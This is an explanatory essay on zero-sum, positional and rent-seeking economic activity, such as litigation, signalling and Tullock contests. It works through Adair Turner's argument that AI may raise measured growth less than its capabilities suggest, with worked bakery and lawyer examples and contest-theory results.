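# How much of the economy is zero-sum, and what smarter AI can add to it

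## What counts as productive, zero-sum and positional

Some work adds to the goods and services people have, and some only settles who gets them. Economists have long written about this distinction, often when writing about monopoly, theft and lawsuits. The distinction now matters for forecasts of how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect economic growth. If much paid work only settles who gets what, then AI that makes everyone better at that work may barely change the total amount of goods and services.

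A bakery can make a productive purchase and a zero-sum one in the same month. Suppose it buys a better oven and bakes a fifth more bread with the same flour and hours of work. It then hires a better lawyer to beat a rival bakery to the lease on a shop next to the railway station. The two purchases may be equally profitable for the owner, but the oven gave the town more bread, while the lawyer only changed which bakery got the shop.

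The extra bread is useful output, meaning goods and services that people value for themselves, excluding what they spend on deciding who gets them. The lawyer's work was a zero-sum activity, in which one party gains what another loses, so more of it adds nothing to the total. The shop is, at least in part, a positional good, one whose value to its owner depends on having more or better than others have. Its site is good because the other sites in town are worse, and not every bakery can be next to the station. Attractively located property is also the main example of a positional good in *Capitalism in the age of robots* (2018), a lecture by Adair Turner, a former chairman of Britain's Financial Services Authority.

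The owner of the bakery cares about the private return, which is what an activity earns for the person or firm doing it. The social return is what it adds for everyone together. For the oven the two are close, and if bread gets cheaper the customers gain as well. For the lawyer they are far apart, because the social return includes the rival's lost profit. That loss is a spillover, a benefit or harm that falls on people who are not party to the activity. Spillovers can raise or lower the social return. Shavell (1997), in *The Fundamental Divergence Between the Private and the Social Motive*, pointed out that someone who sues ignores the legal costs that the suit forces on others, and also ignores its effect in making people more careful not to cause harm. So a society can have too much litigation or too little, and no one can tell which from the size of the lawyers' fees.

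### The first lawyer and the hundredth

"Zero-sum" describes the effect of doing a bit more of something. It seldom fits a whole job, so none of this makes law a zero-sum occupation.

In *Value Creation by Business Lawyers*, the law professor Ronald Gilson (1984) proposed a test for lawyers who handle business deals. A lawyer passes only if taking part makes the deal worth more to both clients combined, net of legal fees. Outwitting a dull opponent fails the test because it only moves money from one client to the other. If lawyers offered nothing else, two clients who could decide jointly beforehand would hire none, because each would know that if one side hired a lawyer, the other would too.

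But business lawyers also lower transaction costs, the costs of finding partners, agreeing terms and enforcing the agreement, and some deals would not happen without this work. For example, the buyer and seller of a company often disagree about its prospects, which can stop the sale. A lawyer can draft an earnout, a clause that makes part of the price depend on the company's later performance, so that the two sides can make a deal without settling the disagreement. Lawyers also draft warranties, in which the seller vouches for facts that the buyer would otherwise pay to investigate.

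The test still doesn't measure the full social return, because it covers only the two clients. Gilson observed that a lawyer can make a deal worth more to both of them by persuading a regulator that a costly rule does not apply. But the people the rule protected may lose as much or more.

The same work can be useful on average and useless at the margin, as an invented example shows. Suppose the bakery and its new landlord could agree to a vague lease worth only $60,000 to the two of them together, because both expect quarrels. If each spends $5,000 on a lawyer, they get a clear lease worth $100,000. If each then spends another $5,000 to argue over who pays for the roof, and the lawyers are equally good, the split is the same as it would have been without the extra spending. The legal work cost $20,000 in all and added $40,000, so its average value was two dollars for every dollar spent, but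 the marginal value of the last $10,000 was zero.

The value that cheaper or better legal work adds therefore depends on how much legal help the parties already have. A first lawyer can add value for a small shopkeeper who used to sign the landlord's standard form unread. But when two large companies already have a hundred lawyers each, one more mostly offsets the work of lawyers on the other side.

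How work feels to the person doing it doesn't show whether it is productive either. In *The Zero-Sum Economy*, an article for the opinion site Project Syndicate, Turner imagined a gifted fundraiser who believes in a charity and wins it a larger share of the available donations. The fundraiser goes home feeling useful, but may only have taken money from another charity with an equally devoted fundraiser. Turner's test is whether more skill can raise human welfare "given the skill, effort, and technology applied on the other side". He added that many jobs mix creative work with merely distributive work, which is one reason the zero-sum share of an economy is hard to measure.

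### Waste and redistribution

In a strictly zero-sum situation, such as a bet between friends, the winners' gains exactly equal the losers' losses. The oven is positive-sum because the total grows. The fight over the station lease is strictly negative-sum, because one bakery gains roughly what the other loses and both pay lawyers. People usually still call such fights zero-sum because they are thinking of the gains and losses from the outcome, not the added cost of the effort.

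That cost is easy to confuse with the transfer itself. Posner (1974), in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, separated the two with the example of theft. A thief takes three radios from a house and drops one on the way out. Two radios have changed owners, which hurts the victim and benefits the thief but leaves the number of working radios the same. The third is broken, so the victim's loss is nobody's gain. The time the thief spent stealing and the money households spent protecting themselves are also losses, because both could have produced something else. Posner was writing about monopoly. Economists had treated a monopoly's higher price as a mere transfer from customers to the monopolist, but firms also spend resources trying to get the monopoly in order to collect that money. Economists call this rent-seeking, which means spending resources to capture existing wealth or privilege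 rather than to create more.

For simplicity, Posner assumed that firms would keep spending until the expected profit was gone. In practice, the share of a prize's value that contestants together spend trying to win it, called dissipation, varies with the rules of the contest.

Competing for the station lease can simply redistribute money, or it can waste resources. If the two bakeries bid against each other, the winner pays the landlord a higher rent, hardly any resources are used up, and the shop probably goes to whichever firm expects to sell more bread there. If they fight through lawyers, the same money buys the time of skilled people who might have been doing something else. Redistribution may even be the purpose, as when a court orders a careless hospital to compensate a patient, though the legal work still takes up skilled people's time.

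### How GDP treats the lawyers

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the usual measure of an economy's output, and "economic growth" usually means growth in GDP. More zero-sum work can raise GDP, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending largely on who pays for it.

The System of National Accounts, the international standard that the United Nations publishes, distinguishes two kinds of consumption. Final consumption is the use of goods and services by households or the community to satisfy their needs or wants. Intermediate consumption is what producers use up in production. GDP is the value of all output minus intermediate consumption, with an adjustment for taxes and subsidies on products. The subtraction prevents double counting, since the price of a loaf already includes the flour. Identical services can fall into either category. A course that a student takes at a college is final consumption,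 while training that an employer provides to make staff more effective is intermediate consumption.

Turner applied the distinction to lawyers. People pay divorce lawyers out of their personal income, so the fees are final consumption and add to GDP, even though better lawyers on one side cancel out better lawyers on the other. A company's lawyers are a cost of production, so their pay is counted in GDP but does not raise the total.

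For example, suppose the bakery sells $500,000 of bread a year and buys $200,000 of flour and other supplies, so it contributes $300,000 to GDP. If it then pays a law firm $20,000, its contribution falls to $280,000, the law firm contributes $20,000 (ignoring the firm's own purchases), and the total is still $300,000. If the bakery instead raised its prices to recover the fee, GDP in current dollars would rise by $20,000. But the town would be eating the same number of loaves at a higher price, so real GDP, which is corrected for inflation, would not change.

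Real GDP could also fall, because people who become lawyers stop doing other work. If a baker retrains as a company lawyer and only offsets the lawyer on the other side, the economy loses the bread and real GDP drops. If the baker instead becomes a divorce lawyer at similar pay, measured output hardly changes, even though the economy loses the same amount of bread.

Other cases look equally arbitrary. Statisticians value many public services at what they cost to provide, so a tax inspector's salary adds to GDP, while the fee of the accountant representing the company does not. If a company pays monthly for legal software, the fee is an intermediate cost and doesn't add to GDP. But if it buys domestically made servers to run the software, their price does, because companies' purchases of assets that last more than a year count as investment. This is true even if the software only cancels out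 an opponent's. Net domestic product, which subtracts the wear on such assets, corrects for some of this over time, and the United Nations now describes it as conceptually superior to GDP.

GDP can thus rise without any gain in welfare, and vice versa. In *Is productivity growth becoming irrelevant?*, Turner gave housing as an example of GDP rising without a gain in welfare. People compete for scarce homes and drive up rents, which are part of GDP and doubled from 6% to 12% of the British economy after 1985. This example is weaker than the one about lawyers, because a higher rent for the same flat is inflation, which a good price index would keep out of real GDP. Turner's examples of welfare gains that GDP misses were free online information and the hours people no longer spend queuing and filling in forms. GDP also excludes unpaid care of children at home.

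The United Nations' *National accounts and its contribution to measuring well-being and sustainability*, a chapter in the new edition of the national accounting standard, notes that the statisticians who compile the accounts routinely warn against reading GDP as a measure of welfare. The International Panel on Social Progress (IPSP 2026) wants a measure of disposable income to be used routinely alongside GDP. That would bring the figures closer to what households can afford, but it would still count divorce lawyers' fees, because they are part of someone's income.

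### AI agents and the two measures of takeoff

AI agents are systems that pursue a goal through many steps and use software tools. They work alone or in large teams, and at the end of 2026 they often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies, do a growing share of those companies' research, and have solved famous open problems in mathematics. More than a billion people use AI of some kind, so both bakeries and both law firms can use it.

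Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. According to a summary by the research group AI Impacts, *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. The start and end are both hard to identify precisely. Ajeya Cotra, writing in Planned Obsolescence, prefers to ask how AI changes the outside world, for instance how many years of progress in batteries, materials or spacecraft, at the old human pace, would happen in one calendar year.

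Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* separates two meanings of takeoff speed. Capabilities takeoff speed is how quickly AI itself improves as it approaches and passes human intelligence. The report's main measure of this is the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. Impact takeoff speed is how quickly AI's effect on the world goes from significant to transformative. Davidson measures this by how long world GDP growth takes to rise from 5% a year, already well above the recent 3%, to 20%. The AI researcher Paul Christiano also defines takeoff speed by economic output. He calls takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year.

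AI can improve faster than the economy grows. Regulation or safety concerns may keep capable AI out of the economy for years. A lack of physical equipment can also limit output. In Davidson's model, unlimited cognitive labour raises GDP only about fourfold without new equipment or technology. Davidson concedes that economic figures may not show the change until long after AI has become dangerous.

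Zero-sum work would be another reason for a gap between the capability measure and AI's effect on GDP. Davidson weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020, which is a private return, so an hour of corporate litigation counts for more than an hour of baking. If AI took over litigation for both sides, the capability measure would rise by litigators' whole share of pay for cognitive work. The effect on GDP would depend on whether the two sides then bought more litigation, and on what the lawyers did instead.

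## The argument, premise by premise

Turner's 2018 lecture contains a small model of what people do once machines free them from their old work. One hundred farmers grow 100 units of food. Farming then becomes twice as productive, so 50 farmers can grow the same amount and the other 50 need something else to do. In the usual story of industrialisation, they go to factories and make 100 units of cars and washing machines, and total output doubles. Turner imagined instead that 25 become criminals and 25 become police who defend the farmers, so everyone is still busy but total output stays at 100 units of food.

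Measured output would still rise, because GDP includes police work at cost, like other public services, but generally excludes crime. The slides for Turner's lecture *Capitalism in an Age of Robots* (2018) put the increase at 25%, which amounts to valuing each police officer's work at one unit of food. The police do prevent some theft, but the town would be better off if all 50 people had gone to the factory.

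In the lecture, Turner applied the same idea to AI. When machines take over farm or warehouse work, jobs there disappear, because people want only so much food and so many parcels. He expected law to be different because, if software can find every relevant precedent, each side may research its case more intensively, and there may be "literally no limit" to the processing power that opposing lawyers use.

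In a forecast published by Project Syndicate in February 2025, Turner (2025) drew on this reasoning to argue that AI would probably not bring a sustained rise in measured productivity and GDP growth. One reason was that if both law firms in a case use large language models, neither gets a lasting advantage, and the same goes for marketing departments that aim better advertisements at the same customers. The other was that GDP will miss many of AI's benefits because they will be almost free, which would be true even in an economy with no zero-sum competition.

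Turner also argued from history that computers, mobile phones and the internet had no measurable effect on medium-term growth. This may be too strong, since the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) credits the spread of broadband with adding about one percentage point to American growth in the late 1990s.

### Four premises

Turner's argument can be reconstructed from four premises, though Turner did not list them. In these premises, a "contest" is any situation in which parties spend unrecoverable resources to raise their chance of winning a prize or their share of it.

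1. A large share of paid work decides who gets what.
2. In this work only relative ability counts, so equal improvements on all sides cancel out.
3. People spend what AI saves them on each task on more of the same contest.
4. As AI automates productive work, people and money move into contests, so the share of the economy devoted to contests rises.

Turner argued that such work is common, using the economist Roger Bootle's terms "creative" for productive work and "distributive" for zero-sum work. Mitchell, in *When all you do is distribute rather than create*, quotes a newspaper article in which Bootle sorted some occupations this way. Bootle considered doctors and nurses wholly creative, teachers somewhat less so, and the marketing executive of a washing-powder company almost purely distributive, because any extra sales come from rival brands. He also put much of what happens in financial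 markets at the distributive end.

Turner's own list is much longer. It includes cyber criminals and the experts who fight them, divorce lawyers, tax accountants and the officials who check their work, financial traders, compliance officers, auditors, lobbyists, political campaigners and people at think tanks. It also includes Bitcoin mining, which by some estimates at the time used as much electricity as Morocco. The list shows that contests occur throughout the economy, but not how much of it they take up, which is harder to determine. People also disagree about what belongs on the list. Turner predicted that left-wing readers would readily agree to include finance and advertising, and right-wing readers to include regulators. Auditors look like a doubtful entry, since people lend more willingly to a company when someone independent has checked its accounts.

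The claim that equal improvements cancel out is exactly true only under conditions that contest theory can specify. One is that the improvement changes nothing except the parties' efforts. Suppose two bakeries are in court over a lease, and better lawyers on both sides help the judge work out who holds it. Neither bakery's chances have improved on average, but the court is now more reliable, so other businesses can sign leases with more confidence.

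The third premise is about what happens to the savings. Say each bakery spends $10,000 on lawyers, and AI halves the cost of legal work. If both buy the same amount of work as before, they free $10,000 worth of lawyers' time between them for something useful. If both buy twice as much, each still spends $10,000 and no lawyers' time is freed.

Turner's remark about unlimited processing power doesn't settle which of these will happen. As computing gets cheaper, lawyers could use a thousand times more of it without spending an extra dollar. The contest affects the rest of the economy through the time, equipment and money it takes up. That amount has a limit, because no bakery would plan to spend more on winning the lease than the shop is worth to it.

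In some contests, the incentive to spend more weakens as rivals improve. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (2026) models investors deciding whether to pay for more powerful AI. Once competitors' AI has worked out what a share is worth, the share price reflects much of that analysis, so investors can learn it from the price and profit less from repeating it. In one example, the benefit of an upgrade falls by more than half as advanced AI spreads. A litigant can't benefit from the other side's research in this way, because that research is aimed at defeating them. The premise is therefore more plausible for lawsuits than for this kind of trading. Turner noted in 2025 that employment and pay in commercial law were still growing after two decades of warnings about automation. That fits the premise, but growing demand for the useful things lawyers do, such as making deals possible,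 could also explain it.

Turner expected people to move into contest work for several reasons. People in rich countries already have most of the cars and washing machines they want, so they compete more for status and for scarce things such as well-located homes. Contest work also often pays well. In a deliberately extreme picture of 2100, Turner imagined robots producing most goods so cheaply that nearly all measured GDP came from zero-sum work and work that cannot be automated.

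But the freed farmers in the farm model don't have to turn to crime. They could take factory jobs, look after the elderly or work shorter hours, all of which Turner discussed. Turner also assumed that computers would support human lawyers. If AI agents can handle a whole case, a displaced baker can't count on finding work as a lawyer. The legal contest would then use up computer chips and electricity, as Bitcoin mining does, and people would have to find something else to do.

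Some AI spending may already be part of a contest over existing profits. Davies (2026), in *Meet the New Economy, Same as the Old Economy*, gives the example of a monopolist that earns profits of 100 and expects them to fall to 50 without a large investment, but only to 90 with one. The investment makes sense for the firm even if it would never pay for itself as a separate business. Davies argues that if much AI spending is of this kind, it will bring little growth, though users will get some better free services.

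*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) instead finds too little investment in the race between AI models, holding rivals' strategies fixed. It compares business stealing, the part of a firm's gain that is only sales taken from rivals, with the benefits the firm creates but cannot charge for. It finds that society would value a small improvement in capability 17% more than the developer does. Davies is describing companies that defend an existing monopoly, so both could be right about different parts of the spending.

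### A weak conclusion and a strong one

The weak conclusion is that useful output is lower than it could be. It depends only on the first two premises and could have been true a century ago. The fair comparison is with a case where both sides cut back together, and the lost output is recoverable only if they can do that. If a bakery fires its lawyer while the other side keeps one, the bakery loses the lease.

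The strong conclusion is that growth will accelerate less than AI's abilities suggest. This challenges forecasts such as Anthropic's recent scenarios, which, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy, start from AI's effects on jobs and range from 2.4% to 15.4% growth a year. A forecaster who counts jobs or wages will expect too much growth if AI takes over work that only cancels out someone else's.

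The first two premises are not enough to show that zero-sum work slows growth, because a constant burden lowers the level of output without slowing its growth. Suppose a town has 100 workers, of whom 80 bake one unit of bread each and 20 are lawyers whose efforts cancel out. AI then doubles what a worker can do, either in every job or only in law.

| What AI improves | What the workers do | Bread | Change |
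|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 80 bake, 20 practise law | 80 | |
| All work | Everyone keeps the same job | 160 | +100% |
| Legal work only | 10 lawyers become bakers | 90 | +12.5% |
| Legal work only | All 20 lawyers stay and do twice as much | 80 | 0% |
| All work | 20 bakers become lawyers | 120 | +50% |

If AI makes all work twice as productive and nobody changes jobs, bread output doubles, just as it would in a town without lawyers. The strong conclusion therefore also requires either that AI improves contest work more than productive work and the savings go back into the contest, or that workers move into contests. The first possibility deserves more attention than it usually gets, because AI agents are much better at desk work than at physical work, and a lot of contest work is desk work.

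Turner's illustration relies on people moving into zero-sum work. If the zero-sum share of the economy rises from 20% to 30% over 25 years, useful output grows by 1.46% a year instead of 2%. Once the share settles at 30%, growth returns to 2%, but useful output remains lower than if the share had stayed at 20%.

### Four similar arguments

People often confuse this argument with several others that predict growth will lag behind technology. The most similar is the economist William Baumol's "cost disease", which Turner presents alongside it. Suppose the 50 freed farmers become domestic servants who earn half as much as farmers. Total output rises by 50%, not 100%. When farm productivity doubles again and 25 more farmers become servants, output rises by only about 17%, and however efficient farming becomes, the total never quite reaches twice its original level. But the servants' work is still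 useful, because someone gets a clean house. Growth slows because cleaning is hard to automate, so a good cleaning robot would solve the problem, whereas giving both sides of a lawsuit a robot lawyer would not solve Turner's.

Weak links may also limit the gains from AI. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer gives its user 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide what to calculate. With weak links, automating one task helps little until most of the others are automated too, after which the gains can be large. In a pure contest, the limit on gains does not come from unautomated tasks.

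More intelligence may also have diminishing returns. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that extra researchers eventually have almost nothing useful to do, because they must wait for experiments that can only run one after another. The difference between this and a contest is clearest when only one party has the better AI. A laboratory waiting for its cells to grow gains little even if no other laboratory has the same AI, whereas a law firm might win many more cases until its opponents caught up.

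The anthropologist David Graeber's "bullshit jobs" are jobs that produce nothing of real value. In Project Syndicate, Turner objected that this idea leaves out zero-sum jobs that feel worthwhile, such as charity fundraising. Bullshit jobs and zero-sum jobs also have different remedies. The management writers Gary Hamel and Michele Zanini argue that productivity could soar if companies cut unnecessary management jobs. A company can do that on its own, but it can't safely dismiss its tax accountants while the tax office keeps its inspectors.

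### Tutoring, fashion and patents

An hour of exam tutoring can be partly useful and partly zero-sum. If a university has 100 places and every applicant gets an equally good AI tutor, 100 people still get in. The time spent on exam technique cancels out, but applicants keep any chemistry they learned. How much is wasted depends on how far the exam rewards signalling, which means taking on effort or expense mainly to show others a quality they cannot see directly. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025) models a similar competition among research assistants seeking academic careers. When AI makes all of them more productive, more of them send good signals, and the added competition uses up at least part of the gain. This result is theoretical, and the size of the loss depends on the model's assumptions.

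Fashion design is harder to classify. Turner accepts that it is partly an art and that variety is worth having, but sees no reason to think that the fashions of 2050 will make people happier than those of 2018. That test seems too strict. The novels of 2050 may not make readers any happier either, but they will still be useful output because people will want to read them. The zero-sum part of fashion is the value a coat has because other people don't own one, and the value last year's coat loses when the new one appears.

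Whether patent disputes are zero-sum depends on whether one looks before or after the invention. If two companies fight over which of them first invented a drug, the drug already exists and the fight mostly decides who collects the profits. But companies fund such research partly because they hope for those profits, and they could expect little from a patent that nobody could enforce. Some enforcement is therefore productive, even if adding yet another lawyer to a large case is not. Turner put lawyers who protect intellectual property on the zero-sum list, and argued separately that most innovations would still appear if protection were somewhat weaker.

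Turner grants that many jobs are mixed and calls some of the listed activities admirable, such as idealists campaigning for a cause on low pay. He would rather live with competing brands and political parties than without them, and he counts much of his own long career in finance and public policy as zero-sum too. In the lecture, he says that the effects on growth are a matter of degree and that some measured growth will continue. In the 2025 article, he goes further and calls the hope of a sustained AI-driven rise in growth "probably a delusion". Zero-sum contests alone would justify that claim only if they absorbed nearly all of the extra growth that AI could bring, and examples of zero-sum jobs cannot establish this.

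## Contests: when equal improvements cancel out

Whether a contest uses up what AI saves depends on how effort affects the chance of winning. Economists usually describe this with the Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock. Each contestant puts in effort, such as hours of legal research, and doesn't get it back, win or lose. A contestant's chance of winning is its effort raised to a power e, divided by the sum of all contestants' efforts, each raised to the same power. In a contest between two sides, one that does 60% of the total work wins 60% of the time when e is 1 and 69% of the time when e is 2.

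The power e measures how far effort, rather than luck, decides the result. At zero, effort makes no difference. As e grows without limit, the contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which whoever makes the most effort is certain to win and the losers don't get their effort back. Economists have applied such formulas to subjects including advertising, lobbying, patent races, litigation and war (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013, *Contest functions*).

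The formula has some justification beyond convenience. Corchón's *The theory of contests* cites a proof that it follows from a handful of conditions. For example, more effort must always help, and the chances must be the same whether effort is counted in hours or in minutes. Corchón finds one condition debatable, that a contestant's absence leaves the others' relative chances unchanged. This can fail in a football league, where two teams' results against a third can decide which of them finishes higher.

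### Why the cost of effort drops out

Suppose n equal contestants compete for a prize worth V, and a unit of effort costs c. If one contestant's effort is x, and R is the sum of its rivals' efforts, each raised to the power e, its expected profit is

V·xᵉ/(xᵉ + R) − c·x

It gains by doing more until the last unit of effort adds only c to its expected winnings. When all the contestants do the same amount, the last unit adds e(n−1)V/(n²x). Setting this equal to c gives the effort that each makes in equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing their own effort alone:

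x = e(n−1)V/(n²c)

Spending is effort times its unit cost, c, and effort is inversely proportional to c, so c cancels out. Each contestant spends e(n−1)V/n², and together they spend a fraction e(n−1)/n of the prize, called the dissipation. If AI halves c, every contestant puts in twice as much effort and spends the same amount.

For example, suppose two bakery chains are in court over a lease worth $1 million to either of them, and e is 1. Each spends $250,000, whatever legal research costs. That buys 500 hours at $500 an hour, or 50,000 hours at $5 an hour. If one chain raised its spending to $300,000, its chance of winning would rise from 50% to about 54.5%. The increase would be worth about $45,000, less than the extra $50,000 it spent.

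| Contest over $1 million | Each side spends | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal sides, e = 1, any cost of effort | $250,000 | $500,000 |
| One side's effort becomes four times as effective | $160,000 | $320,000 |
| Ten equal contestants, e = 1 | $90,000 | $900,000 |
| Two equal sides, e = 2 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |

Tossing a coin would have been worth $500,000 to each of the two chains, but the court case is worth only $250,000 to each after costs.

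Suppose only one chain has good AI, so each dollar it spends achieves four times as much. It wins 80% of the time. Both chains spend less, because the leader is already well ahead and the other chain gets little for its money. The leader's expected profit rises from $250,000 to $640,000, and the other chain's falls to $40,000. Once the other chain gets the same AI, the odds are even again and both go back to spending $250,000.

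Each chain would therefore pay up to $390,000 to get ahead, or up to $210,000 to catch up. If the AI costs a flat $100,000, both buy it, and both end up $100,000 worse off than if neither had. They lose the full fee because only the change in the cost of each unit of effort cancels out.

AI could also change e. If judges used AI to read everything both sides filed, luck would probably matter less and e would rise. An increase from 1 to 1.5 would raise the two chains' total spending from $500,000 to $750,000, though the court might also become more reliable. At e = 2, the chains would together spend the full value of the prize. Above 2, the formula no longer applies, because both sides would expect to lose money by following it.

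The model supports Turner's assumption that people put what AI saves them back into the contest, but it doesn't by itself support the assumption that contests take up a growing share of the economy. If everything in the town becomes twice as productive and the lease is worth twice as much, the chains spend twice as much competing for it, which is the same share of the town's output as before.

### Signalling

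Job applicants often spend effort to show an employer how good they are, and here too the savings can cancel out. Frankel and Kartik (2026), in *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, consider people who know their own ability and can show it only through a costly signal, such as a portfolio of finished projects. Better applicants send bigger signals, so employers can work out exactly how able each one is. Frankel and Kartik define waste as the cost of an applicant's signal divided by what it is worth to that applicant to be recognised. Under certain assumptions, the wasted share is the same for everyone:

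β/(β+σ)

Here β is the percentage by which the reward rises when an applicant seems 1% more able. If β is high, small differences in reputation greatly affect the reward, so people spend more to stand out. σ is the percentage by which the cost of a given signal falls when an applicant really is 1% more able. If σ is high, imitating strong applicants is very expensive for weak ones, so the strong ones don't need to signal as much to stand apart.

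Suppose both numbers are 1, and each point of ability that employers see in an applicant is worth $1,000. An applicant with 100 points spends $50,000 to earn $100,000, and one with 50 points spends $25,000 to earn $50,000. The weaker applicant could copy the stronger one's portfolio, but doing so would cost the full $100,000 it would earn.

In the next case, AI halves the work in every project. If employers kept judging portfolios as before, the weaker applicant could spend $50,000 to pass for the stronger one and come out $50,000 ahead, which is better than being honest. The stronger applicant therefore has to make more projects until copying no longer pays, which brings the cost of the stronger applicant's portfolio back to $50,000.

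The general proof works upwards from the least able applicant. Nobody should gain by posing as someone slightly better, so at each level of ability the extra cost of a slightly bigger signal must equal the extra reward. Let θ be ability, let the reward be sθ^β, and let the cost of a signal be its difficulty times θ^(−σ). Adding up the steps from zero gives the difficulty of the signal that someone of ability θ sends, which is sβθ^(β+σ)/(β+σ). Multiplying by θ^(−σ) gives its cost to that person, which is β/(β+σ) of the reward. This share doesn't depend on the scale of the reward, s, or on anything that makes projects easier or harder for everyone, because that only changes how many projects it takes to reach the required difficulty.

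These results hold only if the effort a signal takes equals a difficulty common to everyone multiplied by a factor that depends only on ability. AI that halves everyone's time meets this condition, but AI that helps weak applicants more than strong ones does not, because it lowers σ. If σ fell from 1 to 0.25, the wasted share would rise from 50% to 80%. If AI instead helped the strongest applicants most and raised σ from 1 to 3, the share would fall to 25%.

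If a portfolio took everyone the same effort regardless of ability, employers would learn nothing from portfolios, and applicants could stop making them. That would end the waste, but employers would lose the information. Frankel and Kartik's formula doesn't cover this case because it applies only when people of different ability send different signals. It also doesn't count the benefit of what employers do with the information. In an extension where firms invest more in workers they believe to be able, the benefit of sorting exceeds the effort that goes into signaling if abilities differ enough. With β and σ both equal to 2, the standard deviation of ability has to exceed its average, which is a lot of variation.

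In signalling, even the way costs rise with effort doesn't affect the amount wasted. Frankel and Kartik point out that in a Tullock contest, by contrast, contestants waste less if each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. If cost rises with the square of effort, two equal sides together spend a quarter of the prize, rather than the half they would spend if cost were proportional to effort. This is a reason to expect AI to increase waste. A law firm that wants to double the work on a case may have to pay overtime or bring in people who don't know the case, but it can run twice as many AI agents for about twice the price. If AI made cost proportional to effort in this way, the two bakery chains' total spending would rise from $250,000 to $500,000.

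### Where cancellation fails

Corchón's equations for a contest among equals lead to a more general rule. If 1% more effort raises a contestant's weight in the contest by k%, the n contestants together spend k(n−1)/n of the prize. In a Tullock contest, k always equals e, however much effort people are already making, so cheaper effort doesn't change the fraction spent. In other contests, cheaper effort reduces waste if k falls as effort grows and increases it if k rises.

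A cap on effort can lower waste. Suppose the court allows each bakery chain 500 hours of legal work, which is what each would use anyway at $500 an hour. When AI brings the price down to $250, each would buy 1,000 hours without the cap. With it, each spends $125,000 instead of $250,000. In practice, courts limit pages and hearing time, not preparation. A chain could have AI write a thousand versions of a thirty-page brief and file the best one, which would wipe out much of the saving. A cap on spending, such as a campaign finance limit, doesn't produce the saving, because each side buys more effort with the same money when the price falls.

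Some work has a limit. Once both sides in a lawsuit have found every relevant precedent, further searching adds nothing, so cheaper search saves money. Turner's remark that opposing lawyers could use unlimited processing power applies only to work without such a limit.

When success depends on the difference between efforts rather than their ratio, better AI raises waste. Suppose luck moves each candidate's exam score by about 20 points, regardless of preparation. A 30-point lead is then worth as much when the rivals score 800 as when they score 400, so if AI makes points easier to gain, candidates have more reason to pursue that lead. In a Tullock contest, by contrast, a lead of fixed size matters less as everyone does more. Azrieli and Chambers (2024), in *Success functions in large contests*, analyse a contest with very many entrants, luck of this kind, and costs that rise with the square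 of effort. Their formula implies that halving the cost of effort would raise contestants' spending from 20% of the value of the prizes to 40%. The share can't rise forever, since people would eventually do better by staying out.

Unequal access usually lowers waste for as long as the gap lasts, as it did when one bakery chain's work became four times as effective. With more contestants, some may give up altogether. In Corchón's equations with e = 1, a firm facing two equal rivals will not compete if its effort costs twice as much as theirs. Total spending is then half the prize, whereas three equal firms would spend two-thirds of it. Limiting the best AI to a few contestants would therefore save resources, but it would make the results lopsided.

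When AI makes opponents more evenly matched, they waste more fighting each other. A shopkeeper who could never afford to fight a large landlord may now be able to, and the landlord will spend more in response. This may still be an improvement, because the shopkeeper may have been in the right.

Sometimes effort makes the prize itself bigger, as when two drug companies compete to improve the same treatment. Suppose the prize starts at $1 million, and each unit of effort costs $1 and adds 50 cents to the prize. In the simplest version of Corchón's model, each company spends $500,000 and the prize grows to $1.5 million. If AI then cuts the cost of effort by a quarter, the companies double their effort, spend $1.5 million in total, and compete for a prize of $2 million. Their spending rises from 67% to 75% of the prize, and they still keep $500,000 between them, so competition uses up everything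 they might have gained from the AI. Whether society comes out ahead depends on the spillovers, such as the gain to patients if the treatment is worth more to them than they pay for it.

AI may also make contests easier to enter, for instance by drafting a grant application in minutes. More contestants generally means more waste. In Frankel and Kartik's version of a tournament, the wasted share rises with the number of candidates and falls with the number of prizes. It approaches 100% as the number of equal candidates grows and the number of prizes stays fixed.

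How many people enter a contest depends on what they could earn elsewhere. In Corchón's model of entry, with e = 1 and a prize of $1 million, five people compete if each could earn $40,000 elsewhere, and together they spend the equivalent of 80% of the prize. If each gives up only $10,000, ten people compete and spend 90%. Both contests use up exactly $1 million once forgone earnings are included, which are $200,000 for the five and $100,000 for the ten. Cheaper entry increases waste most where licences, expertise or connections used to keep people out. If a contest opens up from two contestants to ten, for example, spending rises from 50% of the prize to 90%.

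The same model can help predict whether displaced workers will move into contests, like the farmers in Turner's story who become criminals and police. The number of contestants rises and falls with the size of the prizes relative to pay for productive work, so it would stay the same if AI doubled both.

AI that closely watches rivals could raise spending too. Hinnosaar (2018), in *Optimal sequential contests*, studied Tullock contests in which people act in turn and see how much effort others have already made. Early movers put in more effort to discourage later ones. Five contestants who see the earlier moves make more total effort than 24 who all act without seeing anyone else's. But with only two equal contestants, moving in turn doesn't change the total.

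### What people spend in experiments

In a laboratory, researchers can set the value of the prize and see what everyone spends. Millner and Pratt ran the first such test of a Tullock contest in 1989. Pairs of people competed for $8, and in theory each person should have spent $2. On average they spent significantly more. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reviewed 30 experiments and found significant overspending in 28. The median was 72% above the theoretical amount, and in several experiments the participants lost money on average.

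Overspending increases with the number of contestants. In one experiment that Sheremeta describes, pairs spent 30% more than the theory predicts, groups of four 61% more and groups of nine 230% more. Their combined spending was about 65%, 121% and 293% of the prize, respectively. If people behave like this outside the laboratory, contests that are easy to enter are more wasteful than the theory implies.

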